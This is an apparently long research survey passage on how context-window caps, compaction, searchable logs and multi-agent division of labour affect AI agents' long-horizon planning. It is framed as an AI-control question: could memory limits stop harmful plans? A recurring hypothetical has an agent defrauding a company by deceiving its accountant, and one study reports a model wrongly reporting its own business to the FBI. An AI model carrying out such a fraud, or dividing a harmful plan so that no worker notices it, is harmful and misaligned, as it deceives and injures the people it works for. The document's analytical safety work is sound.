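In one study, agents used ordinary shell commands to search long documents stored as files. Compared with putting the whole document in the context window, this changed scores on seven benchmarks by −0.4 to +40.0 points for Opus 4.5 and by +1.0 to +30.9 points for GPT 5.6 Sol. On the two benchmarks where the study plotted it, the amount of text that passed through Opus 4.5's context hardly grew with document length. The size of a document is therefore a poor guide to how large a window an agent needs to use it.

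### Searching a saved history

*Forget Freely, Grep Later* (Yang, Shi and Zhao, 2026) describes an agent with such a log. The system, GrepMem, is named after grep, a standard program that finds lines of text matching a pattern. The harness automatically adds every message and tool result to a plain text file. When the context fills up, the agent continues from a summary and from then on can also search the file. A search for a name returns the lines that contain it, with a little of the surrounding text.

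Yang and colleagues trained separate copies of Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small model, with a context window of 32,768 tokens and different kinds of memory, including one copy with only its summaries. In one test, the agents read between 33,000 and 968,000 tokens of records and then answered 24 questions they had not seen in advance. GrepMem gave the exact value for 97.4 percent of the questions about stored data and correctly answered 95.3 percent of those about service logs. The agent with only summaries scored 13.9 and 6.6 percent.

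The log made little difference when a summary could preserve what mattered. In another test, where most questions were about causes and changes in a recorded series of actions, GrepMem scored 46.1 percent and the summarizing agent scored 45.2 percent.

In a third test, the agents had to answer three research questions at once, which took about 25 compactions. After training, GrepMem answered 46.9 percent correctly, compared with 38.1 percent for the agent that used summaries alone. The log accounts for only part of this lead, because training had raised GrepMem's score from 40.9 percent and lowered the summarizing agent's from 45.2 percent.

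A searchable log lets an agent correct the kind of mistake that MemAgent made with Bill Murray's brother, because the agent can search for the name and find the passage again. In the payments fraud, an agent that mentioned the cleaning firm's manager in January but did not note the name could search the log for the firm in June and recover the exact words it had used. It would not have to predict what the accountant might ask.

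But this kind of search only works if the agent can think of words that appear in the passage it needs. An agent that has forgotten it ever named a manager might not look. *Context as an Environment* (Lin, Ang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a system called Scroll. As the model works, it writes short headlines recording what it is doing, what it has established and what comes next. When the harness removes an old stretch of work from the window, it leaves the headlines behind, each with the address of the full record. As headlines accumulate, the harness merges the older ones, so the index grows much more slowly than the history.

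Scroll also lets the model handle information without reading it. The model writes short programs whose variables persist from one step to the next, and only what a program prints enters the context window. Lin and colleagues give the example of planning a trip. One program fetches hundreds of flights and routes and stores them, a second searches the log for the traveller's preferences, and a third filters the stored results and prints the cheapest suitable flight. The agent uses the full lists without loading them into the window, so a limit on the window would barely affect this kind of work.

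Running on Qwen3.8-Max, Scroll scored 73.1 percent on questions about conversation histories of 10 million tokens, 5.1 points above the best published memory system. The systems ran on different models, so the memory design may not explain the whole difference. On LOCA, a benchmark in which agents have to act as well as answer questions, Scroll completed 86.7 percent of tasks when the full state of the environment took 256,000 tokens to describe.

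### Long reasoning in short stretches

An agent also uses its window for reasoning, which can take tens of thousands of tokens for a hard mathematics problem, so one might expect a cap to cut the reasoning short. In *The Markovian Thinker*, Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model needs to see all of its earlier reasoning. A process is Markovian if its next step depends only on its present state.

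In their method, the model reasons for up to 8,000 tokens. The harness then clears the context and restores only the question, the last 4,000 tokens of reasoning, and the first hundred or so, which may contain a plan. The model writes up to 4,000 more tokens, and the cycle repeats. Five stretches give up to 8,000 + 4 × 4,000 = 24,000 tokens of reasoning, although the context never holds more than about 8,000 at once.

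The model is given no instructions about what to carry over. Reinforcement learning rewards it only for a correct final answer, so it has to learn to restate whatever it still needs before the old text disappears.

Aghajohari and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion weights this way and compared it with a copy whose window held all 24,000 tokens of its reasoning. The model with the short window did slightly better on three sets of competition problems. It also kept improving when it reasoned for longer than it had in training, while the copy levelled off. Some problems took it as many as 140,000 tokens to solve, more than 17 times the length of its window.

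Smaller windows eventually made the trained model less accurate. The drop was slight with stretches of 4,000 tokens and clear with 2,000, which left only 1,000 tokens to carry over. Even then, the model was more accurate than it had been before training.

Two larger models, GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3 30B, could reason like this without any special training. With stretches of 16,000 tokens, they did nearly as well as with full history, but with 8,000 they fell behind. Aghajohari and colleagues then tried to make the method fail by testing it on crosswords, in which the solver has to keep track of every word already found. The models did about as well as with full history on 7-by-7 grids, but worse on 14-by-14 grids. This fits the rule that an agent needs room for the facts it cannot recover, since restating a large crossword takes the whole grid, whereas a half-solved equation may take only one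 line.

Fixed stretches can also interrupt the model at a bad moment. *InftyThink+* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lets the model decide when to stop and summarize. In training, a wrong answer scores 0 and a correct one scores 1 − ((n − 1)/m)², where n is the number of rounds used and m is the maximum. With a maximum of five rounds, a correct answer scores 1 in the first round and 0.84 in the third. The model therefore learns to take extra rounds only when they help. As with MemAgent, every round in a successful attempt receives the same credit. A 1.5-billion-weight model trained this way did better on competition mathematics than one trained with ordinary long reasoning.

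Neither method gives the model files or tools, so both limit all the memory it can write to. But the problems are self-contained. The question stays in view throughout, and the model has no outside events to remember.

### Planning with one instruction in view

A planner can also keep the plan itself outside the context window. *Planning with Transformers* (Futuhi and Sturtevant, 2026) describes a system called Chain of Computation, which stores instructions in numbered blocks. At each step, the model sees one block. It may write new instructions to other blocks, output an action, and give a pointer, which is the number of the block to read next. The system stops when the model writes −1 as the pointer.

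The design closely resembles Trazzi and Yampolskiy's two tapes, with the blocks corresponding to the long tape. The model works with one instruction and a pointer, yet it can produce very long plans.

In the Towers of Hanoi, the first instruction might be to move three disks from peg A to peg C. The model replaces it with three simpler instructions: move two disks from A to B, move the third disk from A to C, and move two disks from B to C. It breaks down the two-disk instructions in the same way until only single moves remain.

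The pointers caused errors at first, because a 15-disk puzzle takes 32,767 moves and the model has to calculate with large block numbers, including some it has never seen. When Futuhi and Sturtevant held back 5 percent of the possible instructions from training, the system solved an average of 92 percent of puzzles with 1 to 15 disks. When they held back half, it solved 41 percent. Most of the failures were errors in calculating the next block number, and these errors disappeared when the experimenters handled the arithmetic separately.

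A second version replaced the pointers with a stack of instructions. The model always takes the top instruction and puts any new ones on top. This version solved every puzzle with up to 20 disks. The longest of these plans has 1,048,575 moves, but the stack never holds more than 39 instructions, because each level of simplification adds only two.

The same approach can carry out a general search. Futuhi and Sturtevant trained a model of roughly 12 million weights to perform depth-first search in mazes, with the stack holding the positions still to explore. The model succeeded in 449 of 450 searches on mazes it had not seen before. When Qwen3.5-9B, a general language model about 778 times larger, replaced the small model, it failed every search.

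These models were trained on correct steps from known planning procedures. Each learned to carry out one procedure reliably, and none invented its own. The experiments show that a model can execute a very long plan while seeing almost none of it, but they don't show that a model with such a narrow view could work out how to defraud a company.

Futuhi and Sturtevant also give a mathematical reason to limit what the model sees. Suppose the model makes an error at each step with probability ε and later recovers from an error with probability at most c. After a very long run, the result is wrong with probability at least ε/(c + ε). If c is nine times ε, this minimum is 10 percent. In their model of a transformer, irrelevant text raises ε as it accumulates, until the output is little better than a random guess. Showing the model only the relevant block keeps ε constant, but the formula still applies,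 so a long plan can still go wrong even when the context is short.

### Running a business from notes

Puzzles and bug reports specify exactly what an agent has to do. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser task that is closer to the payments fraud. The agent runs a simulated start-up for a year, with $200,000 and eight employees. It chooses contracts, assigns staff and has to meet a payroll that grows with every completed job. About a third of its clients are dishonest. They offer attractive fees, but the work at least triples once the agent accepts a job, and the agent almost always misses the deadline.

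The agent has to find out which clients to avoid and remember them for months. Its context keeps only the last 20 turns, but it has a scratchpad that the harness shows it on every turn. He et al. tested 12 models, with three runs each. Three models finished with more than a million dollars on average, namely Claude Opus 4.6 ($1.27 million), GLM-5 ($1.21 million) and GPT-5.4. Seven models ended with less money than they started with.

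The three best models wrote in their scratchpads between 2.7 and 10.6 times per 100 turns, while most of the others did so less than once per 100 turns. Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote its notes about 34 times per run. It first recorded how the simulation worked, then wrote rules for itself, and by about turn 25 had a list of clients to avoid. In two-thirds of all runs, the model never made such a list.

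In YC-Bench, He and colleagues call scratchpad use the strongest predictor of success but give no figure for it. Their averages for the 12 models imply a rank correlation of about 0.66 between how often a model wrote notes and how much money it finished with. The correlation is substantial, but it does not show that the notes caused the success, since a more capable model would probably both write better notes and make better decisions. Running the same models without the scratchpad would settle the question, but YC-Bench did not include that experiment.

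Several models kept good notes and then ignored them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote notes often, yet went bankrupt in two of its three runs. In one of those runs, it worked out on turn 7 how to check whether a job was feasible and decided to take one job at a time. On the next turn, it accepted four jobs without checking any. Grok 4.20 noted that it was running out of money and then took a job from a client whose earlier jobs had all failed. Even Claude Opus 4.6 once accepted work from a client on its own blacklist. Like a patient with a memory notebook, an agent benefits from its notes only if it acts on them, however much it can store.

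The simulator also kept a count of successes and failures for each client and a full financial ledger, and agents could ask for either at any time. A model that wrote nothing down could still have identified the dishonest clients with a single query. The result is therefore weaker evidence of how agents perform without notes than the 20-turn limit suggests.

More context did not reliably help. He and colleagues tested four of the models with windows of 20, 30, 40 and 50 turns. Three made the most money with 30 turns, and GPT-5.4 made the most with 20. The best size is uncertain because there were only three runs per setting, but the experiment gives no evidence that the small window limited the agents' performance.

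Agents can also use programs to do part of their planning. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) simulates a start-up for 500 days and gives the agent access to the company's databases through code. The strongest agents wrote programs that forecast when customers would leave and how much cash the company would have under different scenarios. Such a program can compare thousands of possible futures and return a few numbers, which take up very little of the context window. Models still found the task hard, particularly when they had to combine planning with noisy information and changing conditions.

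### The memory left outside the cap

Nearly all of these experiments capped the context window but left the agent a larger store. On SWE-bench, the software project serves as memory. If an agent's summary omits a change it made to a file, the agent can list its changes with one command. GrepMem and Scroll save everything. Chain of Computation keeps the rest of the plan in its blocks or its stack. Schuurmans proved that, with such a store, a small window doesn't limit what an agent can compute in principle. The experiments suggest that, in practice, a small window often reduces capable models' performance only slightly. They don't measure the effect of capping the files, logs and records too.

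The reasoning experiments come closest, since their models had no files. But a mathematics problem does not change while the model works on it, and solving it requires no outside facts. An agent dealing with an accountant for six months would have to remember what each had said, and carrying over 4,000 tokens might or might not be enough.

None of the experiments tested whether an agent can keep a goal of its own. After every compaction, Belcak and colleagues' harness gave the agent its task again, and Aghajohari and colleagues' method restored the original question. YC-Bench repeated its instructions on every turn. If an agent assigned to do honest bookkeeping decided to steal, the harness would keep repeating the bookkeeping task. The plan to steal would have to survive in the agent's own summaries or files, or the agent would have to arrive at it again in each new context.

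## Dividing a plan among workers who each remember little

A company can build an airliner even though nobody in it knows every part, because each engineer remembers a small portion of the work and relies on colleagues for the rest. AI agents could divide a harmful plan in the same way. A memory cap on each agent would then stop the plan only if some piece was too big for one agent or the pieces depended on one another too much to separate.

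### Why organisations can outplan their members

Herbert Simon, who studied chess memory with Chase, explained the advantage of dividing work in his 1962 essay *The Architecture of Complexity*. He imagined two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have 1,000 parts and whose customers keep telephoning. Tempus builds each watch in one go, and an unfinished watch falls apart if he puts it down to answer the phone. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. If he is interrupted, he loses only the unit he is working on.

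Suppose the phone rings 1 percent of the time when a watchmaker adds a part. Tempus gets through all 1,000 parts on about four attempts in 100,000 (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰), so he adds an average of 2.3 million parts per finished watch. Hora has to assemble 111 units per watch, but he completes each one on the first attempt 90 percent of the time, so he needs only about 1,200 additions.

Simon called a system nearly decomposable if its parts interact strongly within units and only weakly between them. One of his examples was a building with thick walls between the rooms and thin partitions inside them. Heat soon evens out within each room but passes slowly from one room to the next. A single temperature for a whole room is therefore enough to predict how it will warm its neighbour.

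Organisations save memory in the same way. A purchasing department has to know how many engines the factory needs and when, but not how a mechanic fits them. If 100 people have to consult one another, 4,950 pairs must keep in touch. If they form ten teams of ten, and each team has one representative who deals with the other representatives, only 495 pairs must keep in touch, and nobody has more than 18 contacts.

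Part of the payments fraud would be easy to divide among agents. An agent that sends the invoices needs the fake firm's name, the date of the last invoice and a maximum amount. But the contract that one agent writes in June has to match what another agent told the accountant in January, so either one agent must do both jobs or the two must share a record.

### Ten minutes per person

Ought, a non-profit research organisation, studied factored cognition, the hypothesis that workers can solve hard problems by breaking them into small tasks that each need little context. If the hypothesis is true, developers might be able to build a capable AI system out of steps small enough for people to check.

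One test was a game called relay programming. An organiser picks a programming puzzle that would take one person hours. The first player works on it for ten minutes, then passes notes and code to the next player, who continues from there, and so on. A typical puzzle asks for the smallest cube whose digits can be arranged to make exactly five cubes, counting itself. The digits of 41063625, which is 345 cubed, can be arranged to make exactly three.

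Most of the relays did not reach a correct answer. Part of the difficulty is the time players need to catch up. With ten-minute turns, a five-hour problem needs 30 players if each can start at once and 60 if each spends five minutes reading. If the notes take ten minutes to read, no number of players is enough. One participant later said that the game had changed how they documented their own projects, so that they could resume them faster.

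Some pieces could be worked on independently. A puzzle about prime numbers needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, and a player could write that in ten minutes without understanding the rest. The cube puzzle depends more on an idea: sort each cube's digits and look for five cubes whose sorted digits match. That idea fits in one line of notes, but a player has to think of it within ten minutes.

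The relay was a severe test of factored cognition. In most versions of the hypothesis, the work forms a tree in which a worker can pass parts of a question to others and combine their answers, so nobody has to take over a half-finished project. Supporters also expected to need far more workers than a relay had, with software to help divide the questions and reuse earlier answers. This makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because a small group's failure can always be blamed on its size.

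AI agents have an advantage over human players because they can read several pages of notes in seconds. Belcak and colleagues in effect ran a relay when they allowed only one action per context, and this limit hardly reduced the strongest models' performance.

### A million moves, one call each

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) divided a plan about as finely as possible, making a separate call to a language model for each of the 1,048,575 moves needed to solve the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks. Every prompt contained the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, which could fit in 33 bits. The model replied with the next move and the resulting position, and the harness copied these into the next prompt.

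In earlier tests, models that had to write out the whole solution usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, which take 31 or 63 moves. Beyond that, their success rate fell to zero. When Meyerson and colleagues tested single moves, the error rate stayed about the same as they added disks. The prompt for one move contains no history, so it doesn't become more confusing as the plan gets longer.

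The experiment used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that does not reason at length before answering. It made roughly one error per 1,000 moves, which would mean about 1,000 errors over the whole puzzle. The harness therefore asked for each move repeatedly, counting each answer as a vote, until one answer was k votes ahead of every other.

Suppose the model gives the right answer with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. This is the worst case, because wrong votes that are spread over several answers are less likely to win. The right answer then wins with probability

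pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

Any series of votes in which the right answer wins contains k more right votes than wrong ones. Changing every right vote to a wrong one, and every wrong vote to a right one, gives a series of the same length in which the wrong answer wins. The first series is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as the second, whatever their length. The odds of a correct result are therefore (p/(1 − p))ᵏ to 1, which the formula expresses as a probability.

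The table applies the formula to a model that gets 99 percent of single moves right. A margin of 1 means the harness accepts the first answer.

| Margin of votes (k) | Chance of a wrong move | Average wrong moves in the whole puzzle | Chance of a perfect run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 10,486 | about 1 in 10⁴⁵⁷⁷ |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 107 | about 1 in 10⁴⁶ |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 1.08 | 34 percent |
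| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.01 | 99 percent |

With a margin of 4, each move takes 4.1 votes on average, so the model has to answer about 4.3 million times. Raising the margin by one vote allows a plan about 99 times as long with the same reliability. A much longer plan therefore needs few extra votes per move, provided that the model gets each step right much more often than wrong.

In the experiment, a margin of 3 was enough for the system to make every move correctly. According to the formula, the chance of this is 99.9 percent if the error rate is one per 1,000 moves.

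The method depends on small steps. If each call had to produce 1,000 moves at 99 percent accuracy, only about four replies in 100,000 would be entirely correct. Tempus has the same chance of finishing a watch without an interruption. Getting even two matching correct replies would take a very long time. Voting on each move guards against errors before the next move begins.

### When voting fails

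The calculation assumes that errors are independent, meaning that one wrong vote on a move does not make the next vote on it more likely to be wrong. Meyerson and colleagues checked this by running the model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, and it never got the same move wrong both times. But in the full puzzle, a few moves proved much harder than the rest for no apparent reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting.

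If the model gets a particular step wrong more often than right, extra votes make the result worse, and one such step is enough to ruin a long plan. When the model is right 40 percent of the time (p = 0.4), a margin of 3 votes selects the right answer 23 percent of the time and a margin of 4 only 16 percent.

To reduce shared errors, Meyerson and colleagues discarded any reply that was badly formatted or ran past 750 tokens, since both were signs that the model had become confused. Accuracy fell to around 90 percent in replies longer than about 700 tokens. Discarding these replies reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

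Shared errors would probably be more common in the payments fraud. If a model misunderstands how accountants check contracts, all its copies will share the misunderstanding and vote for the same bad contract. Voting also requires the harness to recognise when two answers are equivalent. In the Hanoi experiment, answers had to match exactly, but two good letters to an accountant rarely use the same words. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a language model could judge whether two answers mean the same thing.

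### Carrying out a plan and making one

The Hanoi experiment tested only whether a model could carry out a plan. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and decided in advance what counted as a step so that they could separate execution from what they call "insights", the ideas and strategies behind a plan. Models often suggest the same strategy when asked about the puzzle, but the experiment did not require them to.

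Dividing the work is itself a planning problem. For less orderly tasks, someone has to find pieces that are small enough to do reliably and need little information from one another. Meyerson and colleagues tried a version in which agents repeatedly split a problem into two simpler ones and other agents voted on the proposed splits. They report promising early results on multiplying large numbers, but leave open whether some important problems cannot be divided this way.

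They also argue that extreme division could make AI safer. Small models can do most of the work, and developers can isolate and inspect each one more easily because it has a narrow job. Separate agents would also find it harder to conspire. These advantages depend on who writes the overall plan. A worker that sees only one invoice can't recognise the fraud, so it has no reason to refuse. It also doesn't need to remember the goal of stealing, because the sequence of tasks already serves that goal.

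### Teams that organised large proofs

Teams of agents did more of the organising themselves in two mathematical projects in 2026. In both, they translated known proofs into Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Lean requires even the steps that a proof written for people leaves readers to fill in.

Anthropic used dozens of agents to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days and produced about 6 billion tokens in total. The final proof uses about 29,500 intermediate theorems.

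The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026), which describes the platform that solved this problem, adds that the agents duplicated one another's work. The platform keeps a graph that links every theorem to the smaller theorems it depends on. Any agent can divide a theorem into parts, and others can look up which parts are ready to prove.

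Mathematics is unusually easy to divide among agents because an agent can use a theorem without knowing its proof. The finished project has about 440 lines of code per theorem, but an agent that needs a result only has to read its statement. The statement stands in for the proof, as a single temperature stands in for each room in Simon's building. The proofs also don't need voting, because Lean rejects any step that does not follow.

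Lean cannot check whether a team has chosen useful theorems to prove, so agents still had to plan. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, agents usually checked that each other's statements were true before anyone tried to prove them, which caught several false ones early. In the paper's timeline, an agent noticed on the fourth day that a result marked as taking "days" depended on a theorem that the project had rated at months. The agent found a shortcut for the one case that the proof needed.

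The agents overestimated how long their work would take. On the fifth morning, their shared plan still allowed one to three weeks for the rest of a major section, but they finished it that evening. They showed no sign of the planning fallacy that Trazzi and Yampolskiy hoped to build into an AGI.

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, November 2026) describes a second run with 1,000 agents. It took 28.7 hours, used a third as many output tokens as the first and produced a seventh as much code. Each agent worked on its own virtual machine. The team had only a shared code store and an ordinary database, without Prove2Me. Agents used the database to claim tasks, leave notes and record finished work.

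A third of 6 billion tokens, divided among the agents, is about 2 million each. Even an agent with a million-token window could not have held all its own output in context, and the whole team's output was 1,000 times larger than one agent's. However, the agents' windows were not especially small, and no comparison run used smaller ones. The project shows that a team can complete work far too large for any member's context, but not how small that context could be.

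The other project translated the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of a large class of symmetries. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which takes up roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), dozens of agents produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. The published articles already divided the proof into parts, which reduced the main coordination problem.

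### How much people directed the agents

In Anthropic's first run, people gave the agents the one-line theorem and wrote no other mathematics or Lean. A researcher occasionally set priorities, with comments such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority". The agents wrote the intermediate statements themselves, but they followed a published account of the proof. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with a grant to do the same translation into Lean, said the result tells us nothing about mathematics.

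Nobody steered the agents during the November run, but they started with more help. They received 60 statements to prove (the theorem and 59 milestones on the way to it), the necessary definitions, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 results from the first run. Martin reports that one agent was told to lead and the other 999 to help. The lead had to divide the work, and the harness sent it 19 automatic reminders of the time left.

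Axiom's engineers and mathematicians directed their agents throughout. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 human contributors and shows the initial blueprint that the agents received. The system divided the proof into 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks, according to Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), a Chinese news article. When the agents found that a published argument from 1986 was wrong, two experts on the classification, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, helped repair it.

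These projects are better evidence about planning than the Hanoi experiment, because the agents had to find thousands of intermediate steps and adjust when an approach failed. But the agents knew the goal and the main approach in advance, and none of the teams had to invent a strategy while other people were trying to stop them.

Agents also cooperate less well when nobody assigns roles. Cursor, a company that makes AI programming tools, had agents choose tasks from a shared file and lock it while they updated it. Twenty agents did only as much work as two or three, because most were waiting for the lock. Even after Cursor replaced the locks, agents preferred small, safe changes and left the difficult work undone. The company then assigned one agent to plan and another to see the plan through. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) similarly reports that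 agents work together efficiently when one can treat another as a tool with a clear input and output, but have trouble working as equals with their own goals.

A division of labour can also leave gaps that nobody notices. Mathematicians announced the classification of finite simple groups as complete in 1983, but one part was missing until a 1,221-page work supplied it in 2004. Axiom's agents then found 34 further places where the published record needed significant correction. In a Lean project, a missing proof shows up as soon as someone tries to check the whole, but the payments fraud has no such check. If one agent told the accountant in January that the cleaning firm had twelve employees and another wrote nine into the contract in June, the accountant might notice the discrepancy before any of the agents did.

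## When small memory budgets hurt performance

A team of agents with small memories works only if each member can do its own part reliably. In many of the experiments described so far, capable agents lost little performance when their context windows shrank, but they usually had at least 8,000 tokens and a good way to recover information that no longer fit. A cap can hurt performance substantially when the window is smaller, the summaries are poorer or the model is weaker.

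### Success under a shrinking budget

*Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the loss in performance on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent does errands by sending commands to simulated apps. The apps keep their own records, so an agent that forgets something can usually look it up again. The experiment covered 147 tasks, and MiniMax-M3 both served as the agent and wrote the summaries.

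The study compared keeping the full history with two ways of staying within a memory budget: compaction, which summarizes the history, and truncation, which deletes the oldest messages and leaves the rest unchanged.

Truncation and summaries both did worse than keeping the full history, and success fell as the budget shrank. At 16,000, 8,000 and 4,000 tokens, truncation did as well as summaries or slightly better, even though it discarded most of the history. Summaries were clearly better only at the smallest budget, where agents completed 72.8 percent of tasks with summaries and 42.2 percent with truncation. Even with summaries, performance dropped most on the tasks that needed the most steps. Longer tasks require more compactions, and each new summary builds on the previous one, so errors have more chances to accumulate.

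A second set of 168 tasks shows the effect of difficulty. The context window held 4,096 tokens, or about 3,000 English words, and the summaries followed the standard instructions of OpenClaw, an open-source agent program. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

| Memory | All tasks | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 85.7 | 95.6 | 87.5 | 75.4 |
| Summaries | 71.4 | 87.7 | 66.7 | 60.3 |
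| Truncation | 63.7 | 92.1 | 69.8 | 33.3 |

Truncation lowered the agent's completion rate by 3.5 percentage points on easy tasks and 42.1 on hard ones. Supporters of a memory cap would hope for this pattern, since it prevents most demanding work while leaving simple work largely unaffected. But summaries reverse much of the loss, and even with truncation the agent completed a third of the hard tasks.

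### Losing track of the work

Min and colleagues argue that the agent performs worse partly because it loses track of where it is in the task. Missing facts cannot fully explain the drop in performance, because the agent could fetch most of them again. A raw history shows what the agent just did and how the app responded, but a summary replaces this with a description of progress and plans, which makes it harder to tell what is finished and what should happen next.

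In the first of three tests of this explanation, they took runs with at least one compaction, went back to the moment just before the agent finished, and sampled ten next actions with each kind of memory. At a budget of 2,000 tokens, the agent ended the task in 44.6 percent of samples with a summary, 77.2 percent with truncation and 66.6 percent with full history. With a summary, it often kept working on a finished task or added an answer nobody had asked for.

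The next test measured how strongly recent events influence the agent. At each decision after a compaction, the test compared 24 sampled next actions with the actions the agent would take with full history, on a scale where 0 means the same mix of actions and 1 means no overlap. When the agent saw an older summary followed by the new events in full, the difference was 0.149. It rose to 0.233 when a new summary covered those events and to 0.289 when the events were missing altogether. By this measure, summarizing the new events removed 60 percent of their influence on the agent's next action.

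Finally, they restored the apps to their state at 590 compactions and ran the agent for up to five actions, with and without the new summary. On the first action after a compaction, the apps rejected about 11 more commands per 100 with the summary than without it. A wrong variable name in a summary, for example, makes the next command fail. The agent also repeated earlier commands more often, especially from the second action onwards, apparently to recover information it had lost.

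The tests don't fully show whether an agent failed because its summary left something out, because the summary distorted something, or because the agent didn't use the information it had. Any of these problems would make a long plan harder to carry out. In AppWorld, a repeated command usually wastes a step, but in the payments fraud, an agent that lost its place might send the same invoice twice, a mistake accountants look for.

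### Reliability falls first

A companion study, *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026), ran GPT-5.6 Luna and MiniMax-M3 three times on each of 90 AppWorld tasks, with context windows of several sizes. As the window shrank, the share of tasks that an agent solved in all three runs fell much faster than the share it solved at least once. Smaller windows first made the agents less reliable, while most tasks stayed within their ability.

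Some of this difference follows from arithmetic. If the chance of success on a task falls from 90 to 70 percent, the chance of three successes in a row falls from 73 to 34 percent, while the chance of at least one success in three attempts falls only from 99.9 to 97.3 percent. The result still rules out the possibility that a small window makes some tasks impossible and doesn't affect the others, because both shares would then have fallen together.

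Min and colleagues then looked for the compactions that caused the harm. They took 197 compactions from 82 runs and restored the apps to their state at each one. From each point, the agent continued nine times with the earlier context and nine times with the summary, without further compaction. The summary made the remaining work longer in 151 of the 197 cases, but by more than five steps in only 12. Only 11 summaries lowered the chance of success by more than 50 percentage points. Even in the runs that had failed, most compactions made no difference to the outcome.

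They also proved that the gap in success between an agent that never compacts and one that does exactly equals the expected total of the harm at each compaction. This follows from comparing an agent that never compacts with one that compacts once before compaction is switched off, then comparing that agent with one that compacts twice, and so on. Each additional compaction changes the expected result by the harm measured at that point, and these changes add up to the whole gap.

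Suppose the payments agent compacts its history once a week for 26 weeks, and each compaction has the same 11-in-197 chance of doing severe damage. The chance that at least one compaction does severe damage is then 78 percent. Better summaries could make that figure much lower, and an agent may recover from severe damage. But even a small risk per compaction can become a large risk over a long task.

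This unreliability is a stronger safeguard against harmful plans that allow few attempts. An agent that probes thousands of websites for a weakness can fail on most of them and still succeed, but a fraud that depends on deceiving an accountant may fail after one bad letter.

### Search and terminal agents

Agents that search the web can lose even more performance. Nong, Wen and Liu (2026), in *LEXIHORIZON*, used reinforcement learning to train a model with 9 billion weights to answer difficult questions with a search engine. With a budget of 128,000 tokens, 99.9 percent of its attempts ended in a valid answer, but only 67.0 percent did when they trained it with 64,000 tokens. Accuracy fell from 59.8 to 22.8 percent on XBench, a set of search questions, and by more than half on two other benchmarks.

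The smaller budget did much of its harm during training. Many attempts used up the budget before reaching an answer and earned no reward, so the model drifted towards short, incomplete searches. It ended up scoring far below the original model, which reached 51.1 percent on XBench without this training. MemAgent learned to handle very long documents in about 8,000 tokens, so a small window does not have to cause such a collapse.

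As Nong and colleagues define it, the budget in LexiHorizon seems to apply to the full history of a search, including old results that the harness has already hidden from the model, and not just to what the model can see. In the version trained with a 128,000-token budget, the text in view at the end of a search averaged only 19,300 tokens. Halving the budget was therefore closer to limiting how long a search could run than to limiting working memory.

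*T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run that became an accidental test of how losing history affects terminal agents, which work by typing commands to a computer. The requested summary length did not fit the context budget, and 98.3 percent of attempts to write a full summary failed. The harness then kept only a short fragment of the history. Agents repeated completed work, their average number of turns rose from 22 to 30, and more of them ran out of time. The paper does not compare success rates, but the agents' behaviour matches what happened in AppWorld.

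### When less memory works better

Other experiments found that agents did better with less in view. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had language models run a simulated vending machine business. The agents could see the last 30,000 tokens of their history and save as much as they liked in notes and databases. When GPT-4o mini was also tested with 10,000 and 60,000 tokens, the agents with more memory did worse. Each setting had only five runs and results varied widely, so the ranking is uncertain.

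A full memory did not explain the breakdowns either. Across nine models, the day an agent's memory filled up correlated only weakly with the day it stopped selling (0.167). Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory was full. Agents usually failed because they misread their situation. They assumed a delivery had arrived, tried to stock the machine too early, and then tried to solve a problem that did not exist. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided the business had closed and reported the continuing two-dollar daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

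Newer agents have also performed best with moderate budgets. In *AgentFugue*, Hu, Qian and colleagues (2026) had agents work on the same question in parallel and exchange notes. When an agent's current stretch of work reached a set token budget, a separate model condensed it into a note and stored the full text. With two agents and budgets from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens, accuracy on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web research questions, was highest at 32,000. The study suggests that smaller budgets cut off evidence before the system could summarize it, while larger ones buried useful material under old results.

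LexiHorizon reports a similar result once the overall budget is large enough. The best version showed the model only its five latest tool results in full, along with all its earlier reasoning. It scored 59.8 percent on XBench, compared with 49.6 percent for a version that kept every result in view. It also made nearly twice as many tool calls per question.

Hiding old results hurt performance in the longest searches. Nong and colleagues found 55 searches in which the harness had hidden a result containing evidence for the answer. In 44 of them, the model had already recorded the evidence in its reasoning. It failed to do so in the other 11, all of which had more than 40 tool calls.

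### Why long contexts distract

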